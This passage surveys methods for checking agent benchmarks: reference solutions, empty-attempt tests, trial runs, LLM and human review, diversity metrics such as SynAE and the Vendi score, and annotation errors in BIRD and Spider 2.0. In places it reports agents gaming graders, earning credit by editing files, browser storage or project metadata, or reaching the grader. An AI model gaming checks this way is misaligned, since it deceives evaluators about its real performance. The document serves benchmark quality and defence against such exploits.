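For the rebuilding tasks, the first condition is close to circular because the reference program produced the hidden answers. It will reproduce them unless its output varies between runs or the grader is faulty. The condition can't show that six examples are enough to work out how the program behaves. The results are better evidence, because at least one of 15 models scored 0.95 or more out of 1 on each of these tasks except four. Another 20 unsolved tasks come from the older part of the benchmark. A working reference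 solution shows that someone who knows the answer can solve these tasks, but they could still be very hard or lack necessary information.

A single clean run of the reference solution can also miss faults that appear only in real use. During larger evaluations, the team found three configuration faults that kept some tasks from returning any score. The new benchmark grades each run every 30 minutes, so files from one round can affect the next or reveal hidden data to the agent. The team now separates the grader from the running agent, clears the grader's files between rounds and searches successful runs for signs that the agent had access to the grader.

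### Confirming that an empty attempt fails

The reference solution shows that correct work can pass the test. Someone also has to check that an agent that does nothing fails. Zhu and colleagues ran such an agent on τ-bench. It returned empty responses and passed 38% of the airline tasks, slightly more than the 35% that Yao and colleagues had reported for an agent based on GPT-4o.

Under the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a grader that checks only the database fails outcome validity because it can't distinguish a polite refusal from silence. Task validity also requires more than a working reference solution, which shows that the task can be solved but doesn't rule out shortcuts, such as an answer left in a file.

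Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model in the Wild*, run the check automatically. Their pipeline invents people, such as an audio-visual technician, and fills a simulated computer for each with the files, messages and web accounts that the person would accumulate over several weeks. It then writes tasks that require a browser, a command line and other tools. If W₀ is the computer's state at the start, W its state at the end and a the agent's final answer, the grader computes

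V(W₀, W, a) = v₁(W₀, W, a) × v₂(W₀, W, a) × … × v_N(W₀, W, a),

where each vᵢ is a single check that returns 1 or 0. The agent passes only if every check returns 1. A task has to get through five gates before the pipeline accepts it:

| Gate | Condition | Average revisions per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial unsatisfaction | The untouched computer fails: V(W₀, W₀, ∅) = 0 | 0.05 |
| Judge consistency | The grader and two LLM judges agree on all six trial runs | 1.09 |
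| Solvability | At least one of the six runs passes, using every type of tool that the task is meant to need | 1.16 |
| Difficulty | At most two of the three runs without hints pass | 0.39 |
| Counterfactual probe | An LLM judge keeps its verdict after being told the opposite | 0.18 |

The first gate takes little effort and rarely leads to a revision. But requiring every untouched database to fail would reject all the tasks in which the agent should refuse, because a correct refusal leaves the database unchanged. For those tasks, the grader also has to check what the agent told the user.

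It also doesn't rule out agents that do slightly more than nothing. In an example from *OSWorld 2.0*, a task asks for the shortest walking route, but a driving route passes if the grader checks only the places along the way. The team looks for such loopholes by hand, in the records of agents' runs and with adversarial tests that a coding agent writes. They found ways to get credit by editing files, browser storage or a project's metadata instead of doing the task.

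### Testing for a unique answer

A grader that accepts only one answer is unfair if the request allows two. When the data are structured, a program can test for this by counting the records that satisfy the request. If a user wants the cheapest direct flight on Thursday and two flights tie for cheapest at $180, the pipeline should change a price, add a condition or accept both flights.

One task by Wang and colleagues contains such a tie. A technician needs a surge protector for a rack of equipment, and two products in the shop have the same number of outlets, protection rating and cord length. The request therefore also specifies a white body and a digital display. Only one product photo matches, so the answer is unique, and the agent has to look at the photos to find it.

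This works because the shop has a limited number of products. A program can't list every acceptable version of a report or an edited video. For tasks with a limited range of valid results, OSWorld 2.0 uses more flexible checks or an LLM judge within narrow limits. If the range is too wide, it makes the instruction more precise or removes the task. It can still only correct for alternatives that someone has thought of or an agent has tried.

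### Attempts by several agents

Trial runs can reveal those alternatives and show whether anyone other than the task's author can solve it. Wang and colleagues collect six runs per task from a pool of 18 agents, which combine three openly available models with six programs for running them. A mixed pool is useful because a task that only one kind of agent can solve may depend on a quirk of that agent.

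Three of the six runs include a hint, which a model derives from the task designer's notes. This weakens the solvability gate, since a test case should be solvable as stated. In the surge protector task, only one of the six runs succeeded, and it had a hint. The pipeline accepted the task and labelled it hard. Across all accepted tasks, runs succeeded 46% of the time with a hint and 21% without one. The team's later trial of 24 agents, including some based on Claude Opus 4.8, is more reassuring than the gate, because each task was solved by at least one agent, apparently without hints.

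Trial runs are also bad at detecting ambiguity. Suppose a request has two equally sensible readings and the grader accepts only one. If agents choose between them at random and make no other mistakes, the task fails the solvability gate only when all six runs fail, which has a probability of 1/64. It fails the difficulty gate only when all three runs without hints pass, which has a probability of 1/8. The task therefore has a 55/64, or 86%, chance of passing both gates, and the pipeline would then record it as suitably difficult.

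A filter that favors tasks agents often fail will also favor tasks whose faults cause the failures. Someone has to read the failed runs to tell hard tasks from faulty ones. In OSWorld 2.0, the team does this with runs by several leading models, partly to find solutions that the task's author hadn't expected.

Trial runs are therefore one of the more expensive checks. A three-hour attempt at a task in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 costs $48 on average across the 15 models and $397 with GPT-6 Astra, at list prices and without discounts for repeated text. Six attempts at a task would cost about $290 at the average price. Wang and colleagues used openly available models on their own hardware and don't give a price, but their generator alone read an average of 70 million tokens (word fragments) per task and wrote 1.1 million. A task went through 2.5 rounds of revision on average, and the pipeline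 accepted 53% of its candidates.

### Review by an LLM judge

An LLM judge can assess things that other automatic checks can't, such as whether a request makes sense or whether the calls do what the user wanted. Its accuracy depends on how the question is put. When Iskander and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 directly whether a request was specific enough, it agreed with people on only 54% of the ToolBench examples. They then had it list the details the tools needed and extract each from the request, marking any that were missing. A request counted as specific if nothing was missing, and agreement rose to 74%. Both figures come from 50 examples and an old model, but splitting a vague judgement into concrete steps is still common.

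A bigger problem is that a judge which approves everything looks the same as a judge with nothing to complain about. In the ProEvolve study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated 200 generated tasks from 1 to 5 on four points:

- whether the steps form a plausible customer visit
- whether the difficulty matches the label
- whether each step supplies the information that the next one needs
- whether the starting data are complete

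A score of 2 or lower meant failure, and none of the 200 tasks failed on any criterion. The average scores ranged from 4.50 to 5.00, although the paper's text gives 4.48 for difficulty and its table gives 5.00.

Li and colleagues conclude that the tasks are coherent and executable. They may be right, but the result is hard to interpret without knowing how many faulty tasks the judge would have caught. Human reviewers found faults in 12% of TaskBench's cases. If the same share of these 200 tasks were faulty, there would be 24 faulty tasks, and even a judge that caught only one in eight would have flagged about three. So either ProEvolve's tasks have far fewer faults than TaskBench's, or the judge rarely gives a failing score.

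The same model's ratings of the software make the second explanation more plausible. It rated 45 new versions of the shop and airline on nine criteria, including whether all the specified tools were present and took the right arguments, and again it gave no failing scores. The unit tests had found broken tools in two of the 15 new airline versions, all of which the model rated, so both broken versions received acceptable marks for "code fidelity". This isn't quite a mistake by the model, because none of the nine criteria covered whether the code runs.

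One way to check a judge is to give it cases with known faults. OSWorld 2.0 does this for the judges that grade agents. It tests each judge's instructions on correct results and on wrong results that are easily mistaken for correct ones, and accepts the instructions only if several models using them consistently judge the results correctly. It also limits the damage a bad judge could do, since LLM judges account for 11.5% of the total score and at most half of the score on any task.

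Wang and colleagues compare the grader's verdicts with those of two judges. One judge reads a summary of the evidence, and the other can inspect the computer before and after the run. If either disagrees with the grader on any of the six runs, the task goes back for revision. In the counterfactual probe, a fresh session of the second judge first reaches its own verdict. The pipeline then tells it that an independent audit came to the opposite conclusion, and invites it to investigate and, if necessary, correct the grader. The task fails if the judge accepts that conclusion. This test is included because language models tend to agree with whatever they are told, and a judge that changes its mind under pressure could wrongly change a grader that was working.

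The probe shows whether a verdict is stable, but a stable verdict can still be wrong. The same model, GLM-5.2, writes the task and the grader and acts as both judges, so a misunderstanding could easily appear in all of them. It may also favour its own kind of task. Two other models provide a partial check. On 100 runs, the finished graders agreed 92% of the time with GPT-5.6 Sol and 92% with Claude Opus 5. Those two models agreed with each other on 89% of runs, so some of their disagreement with the graders probably comes from the models' own judgements.

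The team also tested the gates by removing one at a time, generating new training data and training a small model on it. The average score on four benchmarks fell by 2.6 to 9.3 points. On 33 held-out tasks from the same pipeline, success fell from 21.6% to 3.1% without the gate for empty attempts. Such a large drop is odd for a gate that led to only one revision per 20 tasks, even if it also rejected some candidates outright. Some scores rose, for example from 38.5% to 44.9% on a benchmark of live websites when the solvability gate was removed. Random differences between the training sets could explain much of this variation. The experiment also measures how useful the tasks are for training, which is only indirect evidence that they would be fair as tests.

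### Review by people

People can review a test case by reading it or by attempting the task themselves. Reading is faster, but it depends on the reviewer noticing what is missing. Even experts disagree when judging test cases. Iskander and colleagues independently labelled the same 20 ToolBench examples and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.67 on whether a request was specific, 0.51 on whether it was coherent and 0.41 on whether the tools could solve it.

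Having people complete the task answers that last question much more reliably. Two people independently complete every task in OSWorld 2.0 from start to finish. They check that the instructions and files are sufficient, that the grader rewards what the author intended and that the points are sensibly distributed. The median task takes a skilled person 1.6 hours, so two completions take more than three hours, before any revisions. That is feasible for OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks, but 10,000 tasks of the same length would need about 32,000 hours.

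Before human completion, a coding agent writes tests for the grader based on the expected solutions. Afterward, several leading agents attempt the task, and the team audits the grader for false positives, like the driving route, and false negatives, such as points taken off for a harmless difference in formatting. Both audits are necessary because fixing one kind of error often causes the other. A stricter check on the route would catch the driving directions, but it might also reject a correct walking route in a slightly different format.

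Two people can still miss problems because they may share the author's assumptions, especially if they work on the same team, and they usually do a task in the normal way. An agent trying to score well may do something no person would, such as editing the browser's storage, so it is useful to have both people and agents attempt the task.

### Checks against faults

In the table, "partly" means that a check finds some cases of the fault or finds it only under favourable conditions.

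| Check | Broken tools or files | Missing information in the request | Wrong reference answer | Several right answers | Grader passes bad work | Grader fails good work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Format and schema | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Execution | Yes | No | Only with an independent answer | No | No | No |
| Reference solution gets full marks | Yes | No | No | No | No | Only if it rejects the reference |
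| Empty attempt fails | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Unique answer | No | Partly | No | Yes, for structured data | No | Partly |
| Attempts by several agents | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly, if someone reads the runs | Partly, if someone reads the runs |
| LLM judge | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| People read the case | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
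| People do the task | Yes | Yes, in most cases | Yes, in most cases | Partly | Partly | Partly |

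## How are diversity and likeness to real data measured?

The checks described so far examine one test case at a time. A benchmark can pass all of them and still be a poor test, because its cases repeat each other or differ from what users ask for.

Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) found in *A Matter of TASTE* that the 50 tasks in the airline part of τ²-bench have only 30 different reference call sequences. An agent that struggles with a shared sequence fails several tasks, so the score rests on less evidence than the number of tasks suggests.

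*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents with the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. It found that 88% of the real requests contained little more than a statement of the problem, compared with 7% of the benchmark descriptions. When the team rewrote 381 tasks to resemble the real requests, the success rates of seven models fell by 6.4 percentage points on average, and the models' ranking changed somewhat. For bug fixes, stating how the software should behave helped most, raising success by 8 points. Whether the tone was casual or formal made little difference.

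Some of that drop may be unfair to the agents, since the hidden tests still check for behaviour that the shorter request no longer describes. The team also used only the first message of each session, although a real developer could add details later. Making a request more realistic can therefore make the test less valid.

### Comparing two datasets with SynAE

Wang and colleagues published SynAE in May 2026 for developers who replace or extend real records with synthetic ones. The software takes a real and a synthetic dataset and scores the synthetic one on validity, fidelity and diversity. It evaluates the conversation, the tool calls and the final output separately, because a synthetic dataset can match the wording of the real data but require different tools.

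The validity rate is the share of cases in which an LLM judge finds that the calls or the output accomplish the task. Developers can use a program instead if they have one. The fidelity measures compare the two datasets, starting with how often each tool appears:

TUM = ½ Σ_f |ω(f) − ω′(f)|

TUM stands for tool-usage match. ω(f) is the share of calls in the real data that go to tool f, and ω′(f) is the share in the synthetic data. Despite the name, a lower value is better. A value of 0 means identical proportions, and 1 means no tools in common. If the real calls are 50% searches, 30% bookings and 20% cancellations, and the synthetic ones are 60%, 30% and 10%, TUM is 0.1.

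The next-tool planning match takes account of order:

Planning_k = Σ_h n(h) × ½ Σ_f |ω(f | h) − ω′(f | h)|

Here h is a series of k − 1 calls, n(h) is how often it occurs in the real data, and ω(f | h) is how often tool f comes next. The published values are all below 1, so n(h) must be a share rather than a raw count. Suppose 40% of the weight falls on searches. In the real data, the call after a search is a booking 70% of the time and another search 30% of the time, while in the synthetic data it is always a booking. This adds 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 to the total. Because the weights come from the real data, a series of calls that occurs only in the synthetic data has a weight of zero, so what follows it doesn't affect the score.

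For text, SynAE uses nearest-neighbour precision and recall, which *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) introduced for generated images. An embedding model first turns each text into a point, placing similar texts close together. Let x₁ … x_N be the real points, y₁ … y_M the synthetic ones, and r_k(z) the distance from a point z to its k-th nearest neighbour in its own dataset. Then

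precision = (number of yⱼ with |yⱼ − xᵢ| ≤ r_k(xᵢ) for some xᵢ) / M

recall = (number of xᵢ with |xᵢ − yⱼ| ≤ r_k(yⱼ) for some yⱼ) / N

Each case is a point with a circle around it that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour. Precision is the share of synthetic cases that fall inside at least one real case's circle, which indicates how realistic the synthetic cases are. Recall is the share of real cases that fall inside at least one synthetic case's circle, which indicates how much of the real variety the synthetic set covers.

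*Rarity Score* (2022) points out that recall can be far too high because an isolated synthetic case gets a very wide circle. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, 180 of 200 synthetic cases contained the same request, yet recall was 0.95. The other 20 requests were probably so far apart that their circles covered nearly everything. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) proposes replacing recall with coverage, which draws circles only around the real points.

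### The Vendi score and attribute entropy

SynAE's main measure of diversity is the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from the way ecologists count species. It estimates how many completely different items a set is worth. For n test cases, K is an n × n table in which K_ij is the similarity of cases i and j, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If λ₁ … λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, which describe how the table divides into independent groups, the score is

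VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ),

where 0 ln 0 counts as 0. For four test cases, it works out as follows:

| Four test cases | Eigenvalues of K/4 | −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ | Vendi score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two identical pairs, unrelated to each other | ½, ½, 0, 0 | ln 2 | 2 |
| Every two cases have a similarity of 0.5 | 0.625, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125 | 1.07 | 2.9 |
| All unrelated | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | ln 4 | 4 |

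For text, SynAE calculates similarity from embeddings. For tool calls, it uses 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer sequence), where the edit distance is the number of calls one must insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. The Vendi formula takes logarithms of eigenvalues, so they can't be negative, but this similarity can produce negative ones. For example, the four sequences search–book, book–search, search–book–search and book–search–book produce one. Software has to adjust such values, so the tool-call scores are approximate.

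Vendi scores from different papers are rarely comparable. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) warns that the score depends on the embedding model. It also depends on the number of cases. *ISE* (2026), a collection of generated records of agents using a computer, scores 51.3 on samples of 500 and 61.6 on the full set.

The score also gives little weight to rare cases. If 90 of 100 requests are identical and the other 10 are unrelated to them and to each other, the Vendi score is only 1.7. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) describes variants with a setting, q, that controls how much rare cases count. With q = 0.1, the same set scores 9.1, close to its 11 distinct requests. With q at infinity, which is best for detecting duplicates, it scores 1.1.

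A developer who knows which features should vary can use attribute entropy instead:

AD = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of cases with a particular combination of features, such as "museum" and "Austin". If there are C possible combinations, the maximum is ln C, reached when all are equally common. This measure is easier to interpret than the Vendi score, but it doesn't measure variation in features the developer didn't choose.

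### Deliberately damaged data

Wang and colleagues tested these measures by damaging three existing benchmarks in known ways. They used 225 dialogues about tourist attractions from T1, 200 multi-turn tasks from BFCL and 260 planning questions from ACPBench. In one experiment, they masked a share of the words and had a language model fill the gaps. In another, they replaced a share of the requests with copies of a single request. Llama 3.1 8B then wrote new tool calls and outputs for the altered requests.

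| Measure | Original | 90% of words masked | 90% copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T1: Vendi score of the conversations | 9.8 | 25.0 | 1.5 |
| T1: attribute entropy (city and attraction type) | 4.26 | 2.55 | 0.56 |
| T1: Vendi score of the tool calls | 2.9 | 15.3 | 5.9 |
| T1: precision of the outputs | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| BFCL: Vendi score of the requests | 22.2 | 37.6 | 1.7 |
| BFCL: Vendi score of the tool calls | 114.3 | 65.8 | 1.8 |
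| BFCL: tool-usage match (lower is better) | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| ACPBench: Vendi score of the questions | 10.8 | 10.8 | 1.6 |

When the team averaged the measures in each category, masking lowered fidelity and raised diversity, while copying lowered both. A developer can therefore make a dataset look more diverse just by making it less like the real data.

The separate measures are less consistent. On T1, masking made the wording more varied but the subjects less so. An attribute entropy of 4.26 corresponds to about 71 equally common combinations of city and attraction, and 2.55 to about 13. The model that filled the gaps probably repeated a few places because most of the clues had been masked. On BFCL, masking made the requests more varied but the tool calls less so. On ACPBench, it left the Vendi score unchanged, perhaps because the embeddings mostly reflected the long scenario descriptions,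 which masking didn't change.

The tool calls on T1 also show how errors can be counted as diversity. When all 225 requests were copies of the same one, the tool calls still had a Vendi score of 5.6, nearly twice that of the original dataset. The extra variety must have come from Llama answering the same request in different ways. In a benchmark, some of those answers would probably be wrong reference calls.

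In a third experiment, a model saw a few real examples and wrote a similar request. On BFCL, choosing five new examples at random each time, instead of reusing the same five, raised recall from 0.33 to 0.72. Adding more examples helped less consistently. On T1, going from one fixed example to three raised precision from 0.07 to 0.31 but lowered recall from 0.31 to 0.27.

These experiments show that the measures change when data is damaged, but not that data with a high fidelity score resembles data from real users. The "real" dialogues in *T1* (Chakraborty, Dashore and colleagues, 2025) began as templates written by Llama 3.3 70B. People edited the templates, and a program filled each one with 25 sets of names and details. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) generates its questions with a program, using formal descriptions of planning problems. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard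 (BFCL)* is closer to real use because it combines material from experts with functions and prompts that users contributed.

### Repairing a skewed dataset

Wang and colleagues also simulated the case where a developer's data lack certain kinds of request. They removed 90% of the T1 dialogues about cultural, sporting, culinary and guided attractions, then tried to rebalance the data.

The quick method was relabelling, which replaced words in existing requests. "Please find some art attractions" became "Please find some sporting attractions", but the assistant might still ask in its next line whether the user preferred museums or concerts. The slower method generated new dialogues with NVIDIA's NeMo software, using three models.

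| Average scores | Validity | Fidelity | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skewed data | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Relabelling | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| NeMo with Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| NeMo with Nemotron 9B | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| NeMo with GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

The original data had a diversity of 0.72. Relabelling recovered most of the lost diversity but made nearly a fifth of the cases invalid. GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the three generators, almost restored the original diversity with little damage to validity or fidelity. On diversity alone, relabelling differed little from the two smaller generators.

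The skewed data have a perfect fidelity score, presumably because SynAE compared them with themselves. Fidelity measures how closely data match what a developer already has, including any gaps, so a successful repair has to lower the score a little. Small differences in the table may not be meaningful, since each score averages measures on different scales. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such averages aren't necessarily the most meaningful summary.

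### Rankings when tool use changes

SynAE can also run agents on both datasets and calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. Wang and colleagues used three small models: Gemma 3 (1 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). On T1, masking changed the order in which tools appeared, but the correlation for tool calls mostly stayed high. It was 1.0 with up to half of the words masked, 0.5 at 70% and 1.0 again at 90%. Wang and colleagues say this is because the stronger models continued to beat the weaker ones.

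A rank correlation across three models that differ eightfold in size is weak evidence that a synthetic test ranks models properly. Such models may well finish in the same order on almost any test, but developers usually have to choose between models of similar strength. With three models and no ties, the correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and a random order reaches at least 0.5 half the time. On BFCL, the correlation fell to 0.5 with just 10% of the words masked.

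Difficulty can also change a lot even when the correlation is perfect. The table shows the agents' success on T1 and on two synthetic versions from Nemotron. The higher temperature makes the generator's output more random.

| Dataset | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Rank correlation with real data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real T1 | 100% | 64% | 96% | – |
| Synthetic, temperature 0.1 | 100% | 56% | 64% | 1.0 |
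| Synthetic, temperature 0.5 | 100% | 32% | 30% | 0.5 |

At the lower temperature, agent 3's score fell by 32 points, but its rank stayed the same. Agent 1 ranked first every time, so the correlation depended entirely on the order of the other two.

### Counting only valid variety

*Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that high diversity can come from noisy or irrelevant text. For example, an airline benchmark would become more diverse if a tenth of its requests were replaced with recipes. Friedman and Dieng therefore recommend using the Vendi score with a measure of quality.

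It is also possible to combine the two. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) defines effective diversity as

(number of valid outputs with different meanings) / (number of all outputs).

Effective diversity is the number of different valid tasks divided by the number of generated requests. If 100 requests include 80 valid ones, and these express 40 different tasks, the effective diversity is 0.4. Adding invalid requests lowers it. *Enhancing Diversity of LLM-Generated Educational Tasks* (2025) similarly counts distinct exercises only among the useful ones.

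This depends on an accurate judge of validity. SynAE's default judge is Mistral 7B, a small model that answers only yes or no. On 100 synthetic T1 cases, it agreed with people with a kappa of 0.61. That is good enough to detect the drop in validity to 0.82 under relabelling, but not to trust the verdict on any single case. Wang and colleagues estimate that a stronger judge, GPT-5.4-mini, would cost less than $5 per dataset.

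### Repetition in other agent benchmarks

Other teams have looked for repetition in the tool calls, in the wording and in the results. Keren and colleagues examined the tool calls and then built a pipeline, TASTE, to increase variety. A simple statistical model proposes sequences of tools, and a language model rejects implausible ones. A clustering step picks sequences that differ from each other, and a language model writes a task around each.

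| Airline tasks | τ²-bench | TASTE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 50 | 50 |
| Different call sequences | 30 | 50 |
| Different pairs of consecutive calls | 20 | 133 |
| Average number of calls | 2.8 | 11.4 |
| Average weighted edit distance between sequences | 3.8 | 8.4 |
| Evenness of tool use (maximum 1) | 0.68 | 0.92 |

The edit distance more than doubled, but the sequences also became four times as long, so they had more room to differ. The evenness of tool use is better evidence of diversity because it depends less on length. Keren and colleagues also compared 100 of TASTE's sequences with 100 of the same lengths that GPT-6 Luna wrote directly. TASTE produced 68 different sequences and Luna 56, although Luna used the tools slightly more evenly. None of these results show whether the new tasks resemble customers' requests, because real customers repeat each other and few may need 11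 tool calls.

In *AgentMercury* (2026), a collection of generated business tasks, 8.3% of tasks have a near-twin with a similarity above 0.99. Most of this repeated wording apparently comes from templates that the pipeline uses across environments. The pipeline also makes ten variants of each environment, but only 17% of the near-twin pairs share an environment, compared with about 78% if the variants were the cause. Removing duplicates only within each environment would therefore miss most of the repetition.

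A simple way to report such repetition is the share of tasks in the largest subset without near-duplicates. *Automatic Cognitive Task Generation for In-Situ Evaluation of Embodied Agents* (2026) uses this measure for tasks in simulated spaces and calls it the Maximum Independent Ratio. The ratio is easier to explain than a Vendi score, but someone has to decide how similar two tasks must be to count as near-duplicates.

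Tasks with different wording and tools can still measure the same thing. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) looks for this overlap in the results of 16 agent set-ups on 52 benchmarks. It uses principal component analysis, which finds a few underlying patterns that account for most of the differences in scores. Two patterns account for 90% of the variation across HumanEvalFix's 164 tasks. Reaching 90% takes three patterns for ResearchCodeBench's 212 tasks and six for FinanceAgent's 50. Two tasks would not necessarily be enough to replace HumanEvalFix, because a single result is noisy. If the set-ups differ greatly in overall strength, that alone will also produce one dominant pattern.

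### Likeness of simulated users

In benchmarks such as τ-bench, likeness to real use also depends on the model that plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people take that role in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout. For each type of behaviour, they calculated

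similarity = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H),

where M is how often the simulator shows the behaviour and H is how often people do. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a similarity of 48. Only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, for a similarity of 7.

Simulators also tended to provide details earlier and complain less, and the agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose ones than with people. Its success rate was 63.6% with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. On an overall index of likeness, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. In a trial on 50 tasks, telling one simulator to behave more like the participants lowered its index from 70.9 to 64.6, even though some individual behaviours became more human. The team had paid the participants, mostly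 English-speaking Americans, to play customers, and people with their own flights at stake might be even less patient.

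## Do errors and gaps in the source dataset survive conversion?

Live API-Bench keeps a converted case only if the new tool calls return the same result as the original SQL query. This catches mistakes in the conversion, but it doesn't test whether the original query answered the question.

Take an invented hospital database with a table of laboratory tests:

| Test | Patient | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
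| 1 | Ana | abnormal |
| 2 | Ana | abnormal |
| 3 | Ben | normal |
| 4 | Ben | abnormal |
| 5 | Chloe | abnormal |
| 6 | Chloe | abnormal |
| 7 | David | normal |

Suppose the source dataset contains the question "How many patients have had an abnormal result?" The answer is three: Ana, Ben and Chloe. But the person who wrote the SQL query forgot that a patient can have several tests:

```
SELECT COUNT(Patient) FROM tests WHERE Result = 'abnormal'
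```

The annotator's query counts rows instead of patients and returns 5, whereas `COUNT(DISTINCT Patient)` would have returned 3. A converter turns the query into two calls, one that filters the table and one that counts the remaining rows. The calls also return 5, so the results match and the case enters the benchmark with 5 as its reference answer. An agent that correctly counts 3 patients will therefore fail, while one that repeats the annotator's mistake will pass.

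The check can even block a correction. If a model writes an endpoint that counts distinct patients and therefore returns 3, the comparison fails and the pipeline discards the case.

The pipeline's only record of the right answer is the result of the source query, so the number of wrong answers a converted benchmark inherits depends mostly on the number in the source.

### Audits of BIRD and Spider 2.0

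Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited two sources of this kind. BIRD Mini-Dev has 498 different questions from the development set that Live API-Bench uses. Spider 2.0-Snow is a newer dataset with much longer queries, and 121 of its questions come with public SQL. The audit had three steps:

1. A reviewing agent based on OpenAI's o3 receives the question, any hint, the SQL query and a description of the database. It writes small queries that each test one point, runs them and reports whether the SQL is right and the question is clear.
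2. Two of the researchers independently check every report of a fault. If they disagree, all four discuss the case.
3. The researchers search the same database for more examples of the faults they have confirmed. For BIRD, they also include errors that SQL experts at Arcwise had found in an earlier review.

On BIRD, the agent flagged 274 questions and the researchers confirmed 228 of them. Arcwise had found 161 faulty questions, including 23 that the agent missed. The search for similar cases must have added another 12, which brings the total to 263 faulty questions, or 52.8%. On Spider 2.0-Snow, the researchers confirmed 70 of 79 flagged questions and counted 76 faulty questions in total, or 62.8%. The agent cost $0.44 per question on BIRD and $1.11 on Spider.

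One BIRD question about a card game is very close to the hospital example. The user wants to know what percentage of the cards without a power value are in French. The SQL query joins the cards to a table of translations, so each card appears once for every language, and the result is 13%. Counting each card once gives 14,892 out of 31,053, or 48%.

Jin and colleagues sort the errors into four kinds. A question can have more than one.

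| Kind of error | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The SQL doesn't follow the question | 77 | 37 | The query includes the ends of a range that the question excludes |
| The annotator misunderstood the data or the schema | 152 | 44 | An event has several budget entries, but the query doesn't add them up |
| The domain knowledge is wrong | 28 | 9 | A hint equates grades 1 to 12 with K-12, which includes kindergarten |
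| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to a column in either of two tables |

An equality check misses all of these because they are mismatches between the question and the query, and the check involves only the query. Zhu and colleagues give another example of ambiguity from BIRD, a question about the country with the smallest population. If several countries tie, one reasonable query returns all of them and another returns only one. The converted calls will match whichever query the annotator chose.

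Other audits of BIRD's development set mostly found fewer errors. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) checked 200 random questions by hand and found that 34% had faulty annotations. Its automated audit estimated about 37% for the whole set, and it cites earlier estimates from 7% to 50%. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes a 15-day manual review that corrected 412 questions, or 27%.

Part of the spread comes from different definitions of a faulty question. Jin and colleagues count a question as faulty if it leaves the output format unclear, which a more lenient reviewer might ignore. Reading a detailed report of an alleged fault may also have made them more likely to agree. But they didn't recheck every question the agent had passed, so they will have missed some errors. Mini-Dev isn't a random sample, but the team also checked 100 random questions from the full development set, and 48 needed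 changes. The true share of faulty questions is probably between a quarter and a half, depending on how strict the reviewer is.

Corrections by the datasets' maintainers have fixed only some of the errors. BIRD's team published a revised development set in November 2025, but 47 of the 68 errors in Zhou and colleagues' sample remained. Spider's team reworded 71 of the 121 questions, which lowered the error rate only from 66.1% to 62.8% and introduced new errors into six questions. One of these now defines the percentage of motorcyclist deaths as deaths divided by collisions, which can exceed 100%. A benchmark built before such a revision also keeps the errors that the revision fixed, unless its developers run the conversion again.

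### Sixteen systems on corrected questions

To find out how much the errors matter, Jin and colleagues ran the 16 open-source systems from the BIRD leaderboard that they could reproduce. Each system answered the 100 random questions before and after correction. The corrections changed the SQL for 41 questions, the wording for 19 and the hint for 17.

For six questions, the researchers also added data because a wrong query happened to return the right answer. One of these asks who had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, so sorting them puts 11 minutes before 2 minutes. No lap in the original data was long enough to reveal the problem, so the researchers inserted an 11-minute lap. A converter could add data in the same way to strengthen its equality check, which otherwise compares results on a single database where a wrong query may still return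 the right answer.

The table shows some of the larger changes, with scores in percent:

| System | Original score | Rank | Corrected score | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contextual-SQL | 73 | 1 | 71 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71 | 2 | 69 | 11 |
| GSR | 66 | 4 | 68 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 64 | 6 | 81 | 1 |
| CHESS | 62 | 7 | 81 | 1 |
| MAC-SQL | 58 | 14 | 75 | 5 |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56 | 15 | 52 | 16 |

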